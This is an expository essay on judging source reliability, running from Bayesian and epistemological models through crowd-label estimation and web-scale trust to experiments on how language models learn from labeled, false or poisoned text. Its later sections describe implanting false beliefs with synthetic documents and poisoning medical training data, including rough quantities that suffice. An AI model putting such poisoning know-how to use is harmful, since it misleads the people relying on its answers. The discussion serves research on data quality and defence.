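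Suppose that a bridge opened in either 1931 or 1932, and that a web page says 1931. If 1931 is right, the page says so with probability r. If 1932 is right, the page says 1931 only by mistake, with probability 1 − r. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false, is therefore r/(1 − r). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × r/(1 − r)

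Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so even odds are 1 and odds of 4 correspond to 80%. A report from a source that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds by about 2.3, and one from a source that is right 95% of the time multiplies them by 19. If the source is right 50% of the time, its report leaves the odds unchanged. Below 50%, the report lowers the odds, so a hearer who knew that a source was always wrong could learn as much from it as from one that was always right.

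A claim's prior probability matters as much as the reliability of its source. If a claim had a 1% chance of being true, a report from a source that judges both true and false claims correctly 95% of the time raises that chance only to 16%.

This short form of the rule assumes that a source errs equally often in both directions, and many don't. A manufacturer that calls all its products safe, when 95% of them are, is right 95% of the time. But its statements carry no information, because it would say the same about an unsafe product. Their likelihood ratio is 1, not the 19 that the short form gives. For a source with a motive to give one answer, the useful number is how often it gives that answer when the answer is false.

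### Revising trust after a surprising report

The formula needs a value for r, and a hearer often has none. One response is to judge the claim and the source together. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of Anna, who sees an acquaintance on social media endorse the claim that vaccinating children causes autism. Anna thinks the claim is false, so she trusts the acquaintance less. If she had thought highly of the acquaintance, she should also become a little less sure that the claim is false. The paper calls this expectation-based updating, because Anna judges the source by what she already expects to be true.

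The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed the simplest model of it in 2003. A source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which asserts the claim with probability a whether or not it is true. Let h be the hearer's probability for the claim and t the hearer's trust, meaning the probability that the source is the reliable kind. After the source asserts the claim, the new values are

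h′ = h[t + (1 − t)a] / {h[t + (1 − t)a] + (1 − h)(1 − t)a}

t′ = ht / [ht + (1 − t)a]

With t and a both at 0.5, the results depend heavily on what the hearer thought beforehand:

| Probability of the claim before the report | Probability after | Trust in the source after (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 64% |

The model seems sensible in Anna's situation, which the top row describes. But the same row also describes a person who is fairly sure that vaccines cause autism and hears a doctor deny it. That person loses most of their trust in the doctor, even though the doctor is right.

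The error grows if the hearer updates after each report and then discards the report. Suppose the doctor describes three separate trials, each of which found no link. After the third, the hearer gives the doctor's claim a probability of 36% and puts trust in the doctor at 6%. A hearer who never changed their original trust would have reached 75% for the claim. Updating on all three reports at once, with the same model, gives the claim 50% and leaves trust at 44%. Updating one report at a time does worse because the hearer treats the lowered trust as settled, although it fell only because the claim seemed unlikely.

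Merdes and colleagues point out that the all-at-once calculation is the correct one by Bayesian standards, but that a person would have to remember every past report and redo the calculation each time. That is less of an obstacle for software, which can keep a log. But the all-at-once calculation has the odd effect that if a source contradicts itself once on a question, the hearer ignores everything it said about that question, because Bovens and Hartmann's reliable sources never err and so the source must be a randomizer.

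A model by Erik Olsson, another philosopher, allows for sources that are right some of the time and for sources that always lie. The hearer holds a probability distribution over possible reliabilities and uses its average as r. In practice the hearer mostly fails to detect liars, though the model should make this possible. Suppose a hearer has no opinion on a claim and trusts the source at 67% on average, and the source tells the same lie about it three times. With the starting distribution that Merdes and colleagues use, the hearer's belief in the falsehood rises to 67%, then 80%, then 90%. Average trust in the liar stays at 67% after the first lie, then rises to 70% and 75%, because each repetition agrees with what the earlier lies led the hearer to believe and so counts as evidence that the source is reliable.

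Merdes and colleagues tested both models in simulations where they knew the truth. Each simulated hearer received ten reports from one source, and the researchers varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with a thousand runs at each setting. Hearers that revised their trust were barely more accurate than one whose trust stayed fixed at 0.66, and none detected when the source was a liar. Telling the hearers how often claims of that kind are true helped the Olsson version detect some liars. But when nearly all or nearly none of the claims were true, both models relied so heavily on that information that the reports had almost no effect.

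In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter describe a social harm from the same mechanism. They show that when Bayesian reasoners see the same evidence, their beliefs can diverge merely because they began with different opinions of the sources.

The alternative is outcome-based updating, in which the hearer compares a source's past statements with what turned out to be true. People know how good pregnancy tests are because it becomes clear within months who was pregnant. Merdes and colleagues conclude that without such outcomes, neither model can produce an accurate estimate of reliability from nothing. In earlier simulations, reported in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) also found conditions under which no strategy helps. This gives someone building a system that ranks sources a reason to let a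 source's rating change when an outcome becomes known, and to be very reluctant to let it change because the source disagreed with the model.

### Whether agreement is enough

All of these hearers had one source. Several sources that tell the same story seem to offer better evidence, even if nobody can vouch for any of them. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined a number of rather unreliable witnesses who independently give the same account. Each report alone might do little to confirm it. But a witness could tell so many false stories that agreement on one of them would be like repeatedly drawing the single white marble from a huge lot, so truth better explains the agreement.

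Lewis added that no amount of agreement can make reports credible if they have no initial credibility at all, a condition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Laurence BonJour rejected this in 1985 while defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. He thought Lewis's example showed that independent agreement was enough. A text-only model would benefit greatly if BonJour were right, since it can observe agreement among texts without access to anything else.

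Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, showed that agreement among independent reports with no credibility of their own does not make a claim more probable, on the usual reading of "independent" and "no credibility". A report with no credibility is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the reports are independent given whether the claim is true, their likelihood ratios multiply, and the product is 1 however many reports there are. On a two-answer question, witnesses who are right 60% of the time each have a ratio of 1.5, so ten who agree on an answer raise its probability from 50% to 98%, while even a thousand who are right 50% of the time leave it at 50%.

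Olsson also worked out a version closer to Lewis's story, which Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, sets out in full. Two people accuse Forbes of a crime. Either both stood near the scene and are perfectly reliable, or both stood far away and name suspects at random. Let f be the prior probability that Forbes did it and t the probability that both witnesses stood near. Then the probability of guilt is

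after one accusation: t + f(1 − t)

after two: [t + f²(1 − t)] / [t + f(1 − t)]

Suppose two witnesses independently accuse Forbes, one of ten equally likely suspects. There is a 10% chance that both stood near enough to see the culprit; otherwise, both accuse someone at random. The first accusation raises the probability that Forbes is guilty from 10% to 19%, and the second raises it to 57%. Their agreement also raises the probability that the witnesses are reliable from 10% to 53%. With a hundred suspects, the probability of guilt rises from 1% to 11% and then to 92%, because two random accusers would rarely pick the same person. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. A less plausible report can end up with more support than a plausible one if several independent witnesses give it.

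A hearer can learn a great deal about sources from their agreement, but only if there was some chance at the start that they were reliable. When t is 0, both formulas give f, so the accusations have no effect.

Huemer later decided that his proof did not refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he says that the independence condition was stricter than coherentists need. They want to exclude a witness who asks another what he said and repeats it. To do that, they need only assume that, once one witness has asserted the claim, the other is more likely to agree if it is true than if it is false. Under this weaker condition, agreement can be evidence for the claim even when each report alone is worthless. Oddly, two witnesses who both fail to assert the claim would then also be evidence for it. Huemer avoids this by redefining a worthless report as one that doesn't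 change the claim's probability when the other witness fails to back it up.

The redefinition saves coherentism from contradiction, but it is of little use to a text-only model. Before anyone knows what the second witness will say, the value of the first report is an average over two cases. The claim becomes more probable if the second witness agrees, and its probability stays the same otherwise. The average is above the starting probability, so even a single report has some value.

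Poston accepts the mathematics but thinks philosophers have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One night he saw an odd shadow in his toddler's bedroom and dismissed it. Later the toddler said something like "snake" while playing, and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter, who often pretended to see animals, said the same. None of these events had worried him separately, but together they made him search the room, where he found a snake. Poston argues that the agreement made him reassess what each event had been evidence of. Critics reply that an ideal reasoner would have given the shadow slight weight from the start. Poston's other example is harder to dismiss. Someone who takes it for granted that a coin is fair, giving that a probability of 1, should reconsider after seeing 723 heads in 1,000 flips, but standard Bayesian updating can never lower a probability of 1.

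The practical advice is the same whether or not coherentism is right. A system should never record a source as certainly worthless or certainly sound, because no later evidence could then correct that judgment. Agreement among sources builds on a small initial credibility, which has to come from something other than the agreement.

### Estimating answers and error rates together

A statistical method from 1979 appears not to need that starting credibility. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene considered patient records in which several observers had answered the same question about each patient, with no record of the true answer. They estimated the true answers and each observer's error rates at the same time. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of ways to combine many paid annotators' judgments, still ranks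 their model among the most influential in the field.

The full model gives each source a table of error rates, one for every way of mistaking one answer for another. A simpler version, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model when there are two possible answers, gives each source a single reliability. It works as follows:

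1. Start with a guess at every source's reliability.
2. Use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each answer to each question.
3. Reset each source's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

In this example, three sources, A, B and C, answer five yes-or-no questions, and either answer is equally likely beforehand. Each source is initially assumed to be right 80% of the time, so each "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by 4 and each "no" divides them by 4. On question 1 all three say yes, so the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, or 98%. On question 2, A and B say yes and C says no, so the odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, or 80%. Source A is in the majority on every question, so the last two columns give the probability that A's answer is right.

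| Question | A | B | C | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 98% | 92% |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 80% | 93% |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 80% | 93% |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | 80% | 65% |
| 5 | no | no | yes | 80% | 93% |

Averaging the probabilities of each source's answers gives the new reliabilities:

| Source | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 84% | 87% |
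| B | 80% | 72% | 82% |
| C | 80% | 48% | 35% |

Round 2 uses the reliabilities from round 1. A report from A now multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by 5.1, one from B by 2.5, and one from C by 0.91. On question 4, where A and C say yes and B says no, the odds for yes are 5.1 × 0.91 ÷ 2.5, or about 1.85, a probability of 65%. A simple majority vote would have treated question 4 like questions 2, 3 and 5, but this method distinguishes them because C's support counts for less than B's.

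C now looks like a source that is usually wrong, so in round 3 its support for A's answer to question 4 counts against that answer, and the probability falls to 46%. If the rounds continue, the estimated reliabilities eventually reach 100% for B, 80% for A and 20% for C. The method then treats B as infallible and accepts its answer whenever the other two disagree with it, based on only five questions.

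In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) report that the standard procedure often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's original paper, and they call such values implausible. Their software keeps estimates away from these extremes by treating each source roughly as if it had already given eight answers for each true category, 60% of them right. More questions also help. The full model needs many more than the one-coin version because, with ten possible answers, it has to estimate 90 separate error rates for each source.

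### The mirror image

More data also cannot distinguish a solution from its reverse, in which every inferred answer is flipped between yes and no. Here, the reverse changes B's reliability from 100% to 0%, A's from 80% to 20%, and C's from 20% to 80%, and it fits the five questions equally well. A source that is right 80% of the time says yes with probability 0.8 when the answer is yes, and a source that is right 20% of the time says yes with probability 0.8 when the answer is no. The same swap works for every source and every question, so both solutions give the observed reports the same probability, however many questions there are.

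The method reached the first story only because it started by assuming every source was 80% reliable. With a starting value of 20%, the same arithmetic would have produced the reversed story.

Users of the model therefore add an assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual ones: every source is right at least half the time, the sources are right at least half the time on average, or one particular source is right at least half the time. The last is the least demanding, so a developer who has good reason to trust one source on a subject, or who has checked a modest sample of answers, may be able to tell from the estimates whether each of the other sources is right more often than wrong.

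Merdes and colleagues argue that we should expect people to be right more often than not, because human communication would not be worthwhile otherwise. That seems fair for conversation as a whole, but the argument is weaker for subjects where most writing is rumor or advertising, which is where it would be most useful to a model.

*Snorkel* (2017), which describes software that uses many short programs to label training data, shows how much work the assumption does. If the programs have an average accuracy of α and each labels a given item with probability p, then the expected error rate of the combined labels from n programs is at most

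exp[−2np²(α − ½)²]

With 50 programs that label everything and are right 70% of the time on average, this comes to about 2%. If they are right only 50% of the time on average, the formula gives 1, which is no guarantee.

Someone with no grounds for any of these assumptions could decline to make one. *Belief merging in absence of reliability information* (2022) argues that treating sources as equally reliable is unwarranted when nothing is known about them, and proposes accepting only what holds no matter how reliable each source is. In the example above, that would leave only the answer to question 1. The rule is cautious, but a user who asked the other four questions would get no answer, and it would still accept an error that every source shared.

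### Applying the method to the web

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) applied the same circular reasoning to the web on a very large scale. They observed that search engines had judged web pages largely by outside signals such as links. These signals measure popularity, so gossip sites did well and accurate sites with few visitors did badly. The researchers proposed judging a page by whether its facts were correct, and judging the facts by which pages stated them.

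Software first reduced each page to three-part statements, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The procedure then resembled the one in the worked example, with accuracies starting at 0.8 and being revised in rounds. For a better starting point, the researchers could instead set the initial accuracies by comparing pages with Freebase, a large public database of facts. They applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

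The programs that read the pages, called extractors, made far more mistakes than the pages did. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with an example of eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two say Kenyan and two say nothing about it. Because some of the extractors are poor, the five together report "USA" and "Kenya" twelve times each, which looks like a tie. The three better extractors mostly agree with one another, so the method can attribute many of the "Kenya" readings to errors by the other two. The model therefore estimates separately whether a page really makes a claim and whether the claim is true. A language model that summarizes documents can also misread them, and a system that doesn't account for misreading will rate good sources as unreliable because of its own mistakes.

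The software found only one statement each on more than a billion pages, which was too little evidence to judge their reliability, so the researchers pooled such pages with others from the same website. Pooling provides more evidence, but it can make an inaccurate page look reliable because the rest of the site is accurate.

The method's basic formula allows for more than two possible answers, as questions on the web usually have. If a source is wrong with probability 1 − r and chooses evenly among n wrong answers, it gives any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − r)/n. Its report then multiplies the odds of its answer against any rival by rn/(1 − r). For a 70% source, that factor is 23 with ten wrong answers, compared with 2.3 with only one. This is Lewis's argument about the marbles in algebraic form, and it holds only if errors scatter. Real errors tend to cluster, since many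 people who get a date wrong give the same wrong date. A variant that Dong and colleagues also describe handles this better by estimating from the data how common each wrong answer is.

### Copies and circles

Every calculation so far has multiplied likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that their errors don't come from a common origin. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model and says that it simplifies reality. The assumption may be nearly true for hired annotators who work alone, but it is often false for sources on the web.

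Copying adds votes for a claim and also makes the copiers look reliable, since they agree with one another on everything. Suppose three sites carry the same text, two independent sites contradict it, and all five start with a reliability rating of 80%. The method computes odds of 4³ ÷ 4² = 4 in favor of the copied claim, or a probability of 80%. The three copies should count as one source against two, which gives the claim a probability of 20%. In the next round, the copiers' ratings rise and the independent sites' ratings fall, so the error will be harder to correct.

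Circular reporting is a form of copying that leaves a trail of references. A local history page includes a guess that a bridge opened in 1931. An encyclopedia article cites the page, a newspaper takes the date from the encyclopedia, and the page's author then cites the newspaper. All three now have a source for the date, but the only evidence is the original guess.

Shared errors are the best sign of copying. Suppose two pages are each right 80% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. When the first page gives a correct answer, an independent page will match it with probability 0.8 and a copier will always match it, so the match favors copying by a factor of 1.25. When the first page makes a particular error, an independent page will make the same one with probability 0.02, so a match favors copying by a factor of 50. One shared error is therefore about as strong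 evidence of copying as seventeen or eighteen shared correct answers.

To use shared mistakes as evidence of copying, a system needs to know which statements are mistakes, and that depends on which sources it trusts. Researchers have built methods that estimate truth, reliability and copying together, but in 2015 Dong and colleagues described extending them to billions of web sources as an open problem. A shared mistake is also weaker evidence when the mistake is common. Two pages can also make the same mistake without either copying the other, for example because their writers interviewed the same witness or asked the same language model.

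People seem to take dependence into account, at least in experiments that state it explicitly. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that participants trusted a source less after it reported something unlikely, trusted it more as other sources agreed, and trusted it less again when they learned that the sources were partly dependent.

### When the bridge opened

The bridge opened in either 1931 or 1932, and the two years are equally likely before any source is consulted. Nine web pages, each with r = 0.7, give 1931, and one archive, with r = 0.95, gives 1932.

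If the pages are independent, each multiplies the odds for 1931 by 7/3, and the archive divides them by 19:

(7/3)⁹ ÷ 19 ≈ 2,050 ÷ 19 ≈ 108

The probability of 1931 is 99%. If all nine pages copy a single page, they amount to one report:

(7/3) ÷ 19 ≈ 0.12

Now 1931 has a probability of 11%, and 1932 has 89%. The reports are the same in both cases, and only their history differs. The probability of 1931 is 40% if the pages go back to three independent originals, and 61% if they go back to four.

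Usually nobody knows whether the pages copied. It would be natural to split the difference, so that an even chance of copying would put 1931 at about 55%. That is badly wrong. The correct calculation weighs the possibility of copying along with everything else, and it gives these results:

| Chance, before reading the pages, that all nine copy one page | Probability of 1931 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
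| 1% | 45% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 11% |

A 1% suspicion that the pages were all copied from one is enough to make 1931 less likely than not. If 1932 is right, nine independent pages would all give 1931 only about once in 50,000 cases, but nine copies of one page would do so 30% of the time. Even if 1931 is right, nine independent pages this unreliable would all give it only 4% of the time. Unanimity among mediocre sources is therefore a sign that they share an origin. The sign is weaker when the sources are better, because good independent sources often agree.

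The numbers depend on two inputs that the ten reports do not supply. The reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.95 need outside support, such as a sample of verified dates. The chance of copying depends on which page came first, which ones link to it, and whether they share its wording or misspellings. The sources also may not disagree, since the builders may have finished the bridge in 1931 and opened it the next spring.

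A system that has looked up all ten documents may have much of this information in its context, but pretraining usually discards it. As with the painting's two dates, a model gets the lowest loss when the probability it assigns to each date matches that date's share of the passages, here 90% for 1931, whether the nine pages had nine authors or one.

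## Training a model to take account of who said what

Ordinary pretraining doesn't necessarily preserve information about who made a claim. Developers can try to change this by labeling training text with its source, or they can remove text they don't trust. Labels make a model more truthful only if it learns less from sources it can identify as unreliable, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models do this.

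### Why prediction can reward knowing the speaker

A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say the earth is flat. A network that recognizes the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that this is why models develop internal signals that separate true statements from false ones.

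They calculate the benefit in a simplified world where every text makes two statements. With probability ρ both statements are correct, and otherwise the writer picks both at random from a very large number of possible answers. Suppose a network knows all the correct answers but ignores the first statement when it predicts the second. It has to hedge. On a truthful text it gives the right answer a probability of ρ when it could have given 1, and on an untruthful text it gives each wrong answer only 1 − ρ times the probability it should. Averaged over all texts, hedging adds this much to the loss:

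−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Hedging adds one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, to the model's prediction loss if half of the texts are truthful, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Ravfogel and colleagues found that even the smaller penalty was enough for a very small network to develop a signal for whether a text was true. Trained on texts that were 99% truthful, the network quickly memorized the facts and then developed this signal much more slowly.

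Their evidence that real text behaves this way comes from news articles in which annotators had labeled the events mentioned. About 2.1% of the definite labels were "false". Two mentions in the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected by chance. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report of two canceled meetings would count as two falsehoods.

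The signal treats the answer that appears most often in the training text as true, so it measures a writer's reliability by agreement with the majority. This is expectation-based updating again, and an accurate dissenter would look unreliable. A network could also use the signal to predict the rest of a page while still absorbing every claim on it.

### Tags that started out meaningless

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, were the first to show clearly that a label can change how much a model learns from a text. They used the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia, an openly available model, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random strings, so that a training question might be "What did xyz do?" and its answer "Queen". Separate training items, called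 definitions, stated whom a string stood for, such as Cleopatra. Each definition began with a tag, which was also a random string and so initially meant nothing to the model.

The training had two stages:

1. The model trained on questions with answers and on definitions. Definitions under one tag always fitted the answers, and definitions under another tag never did. For example, a string defined as Socrates would come with answers that were untrue of Socrates.
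2. The model trained on definitions of new strings, some under each tag, without any questions. All of these definitions were correct.

When the researchers then asked the model about the new strings, it did better on those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. Yet the definitions under both tags were equally correct, and the model had learned to predict their wording equally well. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently, so the difference must have come from the first stage.

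Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". They repeated the experiment 20 times with new random strings, and they plot the gap but don't report it as a single number. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind a string. On that test, though, definitions under a tag the model had never seen did better than those under the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. The evidence that the model learned less from the unreliable tag is therefore stronger than the evidence that it learned more from the reliable one. When they ran both stages together, the reliable tag did do best.

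The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When it was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on the evidence about individual definitions, and absorbed wrong definitions with the good tag more than correct ones with the bad tag. A model could therefore accept a reputable source's occasional errors even where the training text contradicts them.

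It is not clear how the tags had this effect. One hypothesis is that first-stage training changed the network so that learning a definition under the reliable tag also shifts its answers to related questions. Measurements of how each training item would change the weights partly support this. The researchers also trained simple decoding programs to identify which tag had introduced a string from the model's internal activity as it answered. These programs failed in the standard version of the experiment. So the tag probably affected how much the model learned at the time, without leaving a record that the model could use later. A model like this could rely more on good sources and still be unable to identify where it had learned anything.

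The effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights, and it disappeared when a definition gave the person's name before the string. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe their datasets as toys and leave open whether the effect occurs with the text developers actually use.

### Documents that announce they are false

A later experiment used a model 25 times as large and text much closer to ordinary prose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on false claims, one claim at a time. For each claim, they used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible ones, such as that a golfer turned down a move to a rival league in 2022, to obviously false ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

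The training usually worked. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F, instead of the standard 350°F, used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Models mostly kept to the false claims even when researchers told them they had just learned something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They kept to obviously false claims less consistently.

To test whether sources mattered, Slocum and colleagues had another model rewrite the documents in three versions. One cited only real, well-known people and institutions, one cited believable invented ones, and one cited none. Belief in the false claims was about the same in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of apparent expertise may not have been the cause.

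They then put a notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer notice also identified which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in the glaring falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models cited the notice and answered that the documents were false. Even without a notice, the original Llama model rated the documents about most of the claims as obviously machine-written, yet training on them changed its answers.

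One kind of warning did work, an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. The researchers trained the model on conversations that began with this instruction. When they later removed it, the model no longer stated the false facts.

### Why the tags worked and the notices mostly did not

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. The tags had only a small effect, and even the unreliable tag did not stop the model from learning. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on strings with false definitions than on strings with no definition, so it had absorbed some of the false definitions too.

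The number of documents could hide an effect that small. Suppose each of 40,000 documents counted as an independent report with a likelihood ratio of 1.001, the ratio for a source that is right 50.025% of the time. Together they would multiply the odds of the claim by more than 10¹⁷. Training doesn't apply Bayes' rule, but if its effects accumulate in a similar way, more reliable sources could add little to the result. A careful reader would notice that all the documents come from a single description of an imaginary world and would count them as one report.

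The number of documents can't be the whole explanation, because the everyday language and the notices lowered some scores. A better test would repeat the comparison of real, invented and absent institutions with about 2,000 documents, a number at which belief is only beginning to appear.

There is good evidence that models know which sources are credible, but this knowledge is apparently not enough to make them learn less from less credible ones. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text give news outlets ratings that track an outside credibility rating, though it covered only eight outlets. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models also favor more credible sources when documents in the context conflict.

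The results probably differ because the training data showed which tagged definitions were right but gave no such evidence about claims under the notices. In the first stage of the tag experiment, about a thousand definitions appeared under each of the two tags, and the questions and answers showed which definitions were right. A model could predict the answers better by using the reliable definitions and disregarding the others. In the notice experiment, each model trained on one false claim, every document about that claim carried the same notice, and nothing else in the training showed that statements under such a notice were wrong. The loss rewarded the model for predicting the false text that followed the notice.

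*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked section before each document. They wanted the model to believe any new fact later placed in such a section, and it did so more often as the number of training facts rose. Here the label marked facts to believe rather than doubt, but its effect also seems to have come from many varied examples.

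It is harder to explain why the instruction to pretend worked. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the false facts as part of a role, so its ordinary answers did not change. The longer notice also summarized the false claims but did not have this effect, which is evidence against the idea that the model had no need to store facts it had already been given.

A developer should be able to test the explanation from outcomes directly by training a model on thousands of true and false claims, with notices on the false ones and separate questions that have verified answers. If the explanation is right, notices on a new set of false documents should reduce the model's belief in plausible claims as well as obviously false ones. This training would still require verified answers, which are expensive to obtain for many subjects.

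### How little false text can matter

Slocum and colleagues did not need all 40,000 documents. They also tried 500, 2,000 and 10,000, and found that belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. By 10,000, the model firmly stated the more plausible claims when asked about them, while more documents kept strengthening its belief in the glaringly implausible ones. These amounts are small next to the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. But the documents made up half of a short training run after pretraining, and the same number scattered through a full pretraining corpus might have had much less effect.

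In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the increase in harmful answers to adversarial questions at 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem.

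A small share of false text can matter because a model's answer to a question depends mainly on the text about that question. If a corpus contains a hundred accurate passages about a rare drug interaction and forty false ones, the false ones are a negligible share of the corpus but 29% of the text on that subject. A developer therefore learns little from an overall error rate and needs to estimate error rates by subject, especially for subjects on which little has been published. Outdated advice would count in the same way as malicious text.

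Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares the model's answers with a structured database of medical relationships. According to the same review, it caught 92% of the harmful answers, and 81% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Checks like this require someone to have already compiled reliable knowledge of the field, which is more likely for common drugs than for local history.

### Removing text

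Since notices do so little, developers do better to remove a document they know is false than to label it. Such documents are hard to find. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, describes having experts screen a whole training corpus as impractical and prohibitively expensive. Developers therefore filter with programs that score each document's quality, usually by its resemblance to text the developers already consider good. A well-written falsehood can pass such a filter. Removing every page that mentions a myth would also remove the pages that correct it.

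In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) made a rare comparison of filtering and labeling. They trained models with 1.6 billion weights from scratch and tested them on ten benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, whose questions are written to elicit popular misconceptions.

| Training | Average on ten benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 160 billion tokens, no labels | 55.7% | 35.2% |
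| 160 billion tokens, additional filtering, no labels | 56.0% | 37.8% |
| 240 billion tokens, no labels | 56.7% | 37.8% |
| 160 billion tokens, web address before most documents | 56.7% | 38.5% |

All three changes, including just adding more text of the same kind, raised the TruthfulQA score by about the same amount. The gains may therefore reflect better learning in general, and they give no particular reason to think that filters or labels made the model more careful about sources. Gao and colleagues trained each model once and used at most 1,000 questions per benchmark, so differences of two or three points could also be partly chance. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to filtering, because the corpus had already been through the same filter.

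### Putting the web address first

Labeling documents with web addresses takes little extra work because most training corpora already record them. In the method that Gao and colleagues tested, each document starts with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The loss covers only the text after it, so the model can use the address to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the address. The last 10% of training omits the addresses so that the model learns to work without them. This step is necessary, since a model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3% when tested without them.

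The labeled model matched the average score of a model trained on 50% more text. Putting a web address before a question also affected its performance. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. The model had evidently learned something about how different sites write, and could imitate the more accurate ones when given their addresses. Invented addresses that sounded suitable for a task also helped. This is convenient for developers, but it means a model can respond to how authoritative a name sounds without any record of the source being right.

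A further experiment makes it doubtful that the benefit came from knowledge of sources. Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, keeping the same string for the same site, and the average score was again 56.7%. Labels that gave each document's topic did almost as well, at 56.6%, although generating them took about as much computing as training the model. It seems to be enough for the labels to group similar documents. The model could still have learned which sites were reliable from the random strings, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were random too. But Gao and colleagues did not test whether it absorbed fewer falsehoods from sites that were often wrong.

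Other studies disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while quality scores and broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores can also speed up training. A model given both an address and a fine-grained score learned faster early on but ended up no better than a model without labels. These studies measure learning speed and general ability, which a label could improve without making a model more discerning.

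### Training a model to name its source

A developer could also train a model to state which document a claim came from, so that a person can judge that document. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using a model of 1.1 billion weights and 100,000 short documents about invented people. Every document had an identifier, and every fact appeared in only one document. They trained the model first on the documents with their identifiers, then on questions whose answers ended with the right identifier. They tested it on documents from the first stage that the practice questions had not covered.

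With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. The first document it named was the right one for 47.3% of those correct answers, or about 42% of all the questions. For the other correct answers, it named a document that did not contain the fact. The researchers had restricted it to identifiers that exist, so a reader would have to open the document to tell a wrong citation from a right one.

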